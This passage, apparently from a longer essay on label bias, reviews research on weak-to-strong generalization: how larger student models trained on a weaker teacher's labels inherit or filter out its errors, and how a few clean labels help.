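A model can gain knowledge from its developer's choice of inputs and from pretraining, as well as from labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied how much a capable model could learn from a less capable one. They were interested in how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used small models as stand-ins for the people.

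In one experiment, a small language model, the teacher, learned from correct labels and then labeled new examples, making some mistakes. A much larger model, the student, learned from the teacher's labels. For comparison, another copy of the large model learned from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the comparison model 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the comparison model.

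On 22 language tasks, the students nearly always beat their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. The students did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where they usually recovered about a tenth of the gap.

Similar questions may have appeared in the language models' pretraining data, which would make these results too optimistic. A smaller experiment with images avoided that problem. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet. The student used features from a network pretrained on unlabeled images. It reached 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct ones.

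A student model can do better than its labels partly because it doesn't fully match them. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, this kind of training should end in perfect imitation, and the gain would disappear. Real training uses limited data and stops early, when the student has mostly learned whatever fits the features it already has. A model that can already tell praise from complaint needs only rough labels to learn that the developer wants this distinction, while the teacher's scattered mistakes are harder to fit.

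When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training examples. Stopping at peak accuracy let students recover about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but the researchers needed correct labels to identify that point. Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues strengthened the effect by adding a term to the loss that rewards a student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

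These findings offer little reassurance about label bias. In simulations with different kinds of teacher error, Burns and colleagues found that students gained more when the errors were hard to imitate, but many biases are easy to imitate. Any model that recognises African American English can easily learn to mark down tweets written in it, and a model pretrained on human writing may have already picked up the prejudice. Burns and colleagues have a similar worry about future models, which will probably be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

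### What later work found

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed simple models and found three ways a student can outperform its teacher. The student may smooth out quirks that the teacher picked up by fitting its training data too closely, though this doesn't help if the teacher was already smooth enough. The student's design or pretraining may suit the task better than the teacher's. Or the student may learn an easy, task-specific part from the teacher while keeping a harder part from pretraining. Smoothing removes random error, so only the other two seem able to correct systematic error.

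*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 language tasks. The students averaged 75.1 percent accuracy before training on their teachers' labels and 82.5 percent after. The teachers averaged 79.2 percent, and students trained on correct labels instead reached 86.3 percent. On test questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9 percent of the time, and those answers can't have come from the teacher.

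The gains were larger on tasks where student and teacher made different mistakes. The correlation between the overlap in mistakes and the gain was −0.85, though it shrank to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues adjusted for differences in accuracy. They also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, strong models will gain less from training on one another's labels.

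*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a teacher whose errors follow a demographic group, which is closer to label bias. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This could help if the student is unsure about the biased cases, but it seems unlikely to help if the student has learned the bias well. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the teacher needs to be good to begin with and the student should not train for too long. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews recent theory and reports that students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible.

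### Which errors get through

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) worked out that structure for students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. Suppose a teacher overestimates illness in older patients. It also overestimates illness in winter and underestimates it by the same amount in summer. A student that sees a patient's age but not the date will learn the error about age, while the seasonal errors average out.

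For the main type of student they study, and with squared error throughout, this gives two sums:

teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A,

where A is the error the student would have had with correct labels. The student therefore beats its teacher exactly when the filtered part is larger than A. In one of their examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in two different cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Those are the results if A is 2 and the student inherits either 1 or 4. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, reach a related result for a wider range of losses, in which the student's advantage depends on the expected mismatch between its predictions and the teacher's.

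The admissions experiment fits the same pattern. The model did not reproduce the penalty for women because the 396 criteria could hardly represent gender, but it reproduced the bonus for economists because the criteria could represent degree subject.

Li and Cai prove that developers cannot, in general, use unlabelled data to predict which errors a student will filter out, however much data they have. In their example, every case has three features, u, z and v, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. One teacher labels each case 2u + z + v, and the other labels it −2u + z − v. The target is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v. The table gives the resulting average squared errors.

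| | If the target is ½u + v | If the target is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Both columns have the same cases and the same teachers' labels, but teacher 1 is the better teacher in one column and the worse in the other. Training a student on its labels hurts in one column and helps in the other. The clinic's records had the same problem.

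### Whether the claim survives

Taken literally, the claim is false. The same biased scores produced a class with almost no women or a fairly balanced one, depending on how Isley and colleagues represented the applications. Modelling technique matters a great deal if it includes choosing the inputs, as it usually does.

The narrower argument holds up better, because each of these cases breaks at least one of its four premises. In the admissions experiment, the staff had said what a good applicant looks like. In the health study, the researchers had judged that past costs and demographic details were poor guides to need. The large student models had learned from far more than their teachers' labels and had too little training to copy those labels exactly.

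One could object, with some justification, that this argument is impossible to refute, since any model that beats its labels must have had help from somewhere. Smoothing is a partial exception, because a student can remove a teacher's random errors without learning anything new about the target, although someone still has to choose how much to smooth. For systematic errors, the argument does lead to a definite prediction, which is that a developer without outside information can't tell whether a departure from the labels is an improvement. Li and Cai's example supports this prediction.

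### What a few clean labels add

In that example, one clean label would be enough if it were exact, because the two possible targets have opposite signs in every case. Li and Cai show that the information missing from unlabelled data is often small in this sense. For a developer deciding how much weight to give each of m teachers, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most

v(m − 1)/n,

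where n is the number of clean labels and v is a ceiling on the average squared value of a label. With five teachers and 200 clean labels, that is at most 2 percent of v. The size of the student does not appear in the formula. Finding out whether students beat their teachers can take more labels. In one simulation, answering every such question correctly nine times in ten took 175 clean labels for 2 unrelated comparisons and 749 for 256. All of their experiments used synthetic data, and the theory does not cover the full retraining of a large network.

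The clinic could use clean labels in a similar way. Suppose doctors miss the same share of cases in group B whatever a patient's profile. The records then show how illness varies between B's profiles, and only the miss rate is unknown. If accurate doctors examine 100 random patients from B with the profile in the example, they will find 60 ill, give or take 5. Since the records list 30 percent as ill, this puts the miss rate between about 0.45 and 0.54, and the clinic can use it to correct the predictions for every other profile. A hundred clean labels would be far too few to train a model with many inputs, but they are enough to estimate the miss rate, which a million more of the old records would not reveal.

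Clean labels can also help a developer choose inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a group of people too small to train on, and using it to test which inputs improve predictions of that outcome. Burns and colleagues combined correct labels with weak ones. A simple classifier fitted with correct labels on top of a large language model was right 72 percent of the time. This rose to 78 percent when they first trained the language model on a weak teacher's labels, compared with 82 percent when they trained the whole model on correct labels. Although the weak labels were often wrong, training on them had made the right distinction easier to find.

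Weak labels are most useful when clean ones are scarce. As clean labels accumulate, a model trained on them alone eventually catches up, because even the best weighting of the teachers leaves some error, no matter how many clean labels are used to choose the weights.

A small random sample can also miss the people whose labels are worst. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population, 100 randomly chosen clean labels have a 37 percent chance of including nobody from it. A developer who suspects bias against a small group should deliberately include that group in the sample.
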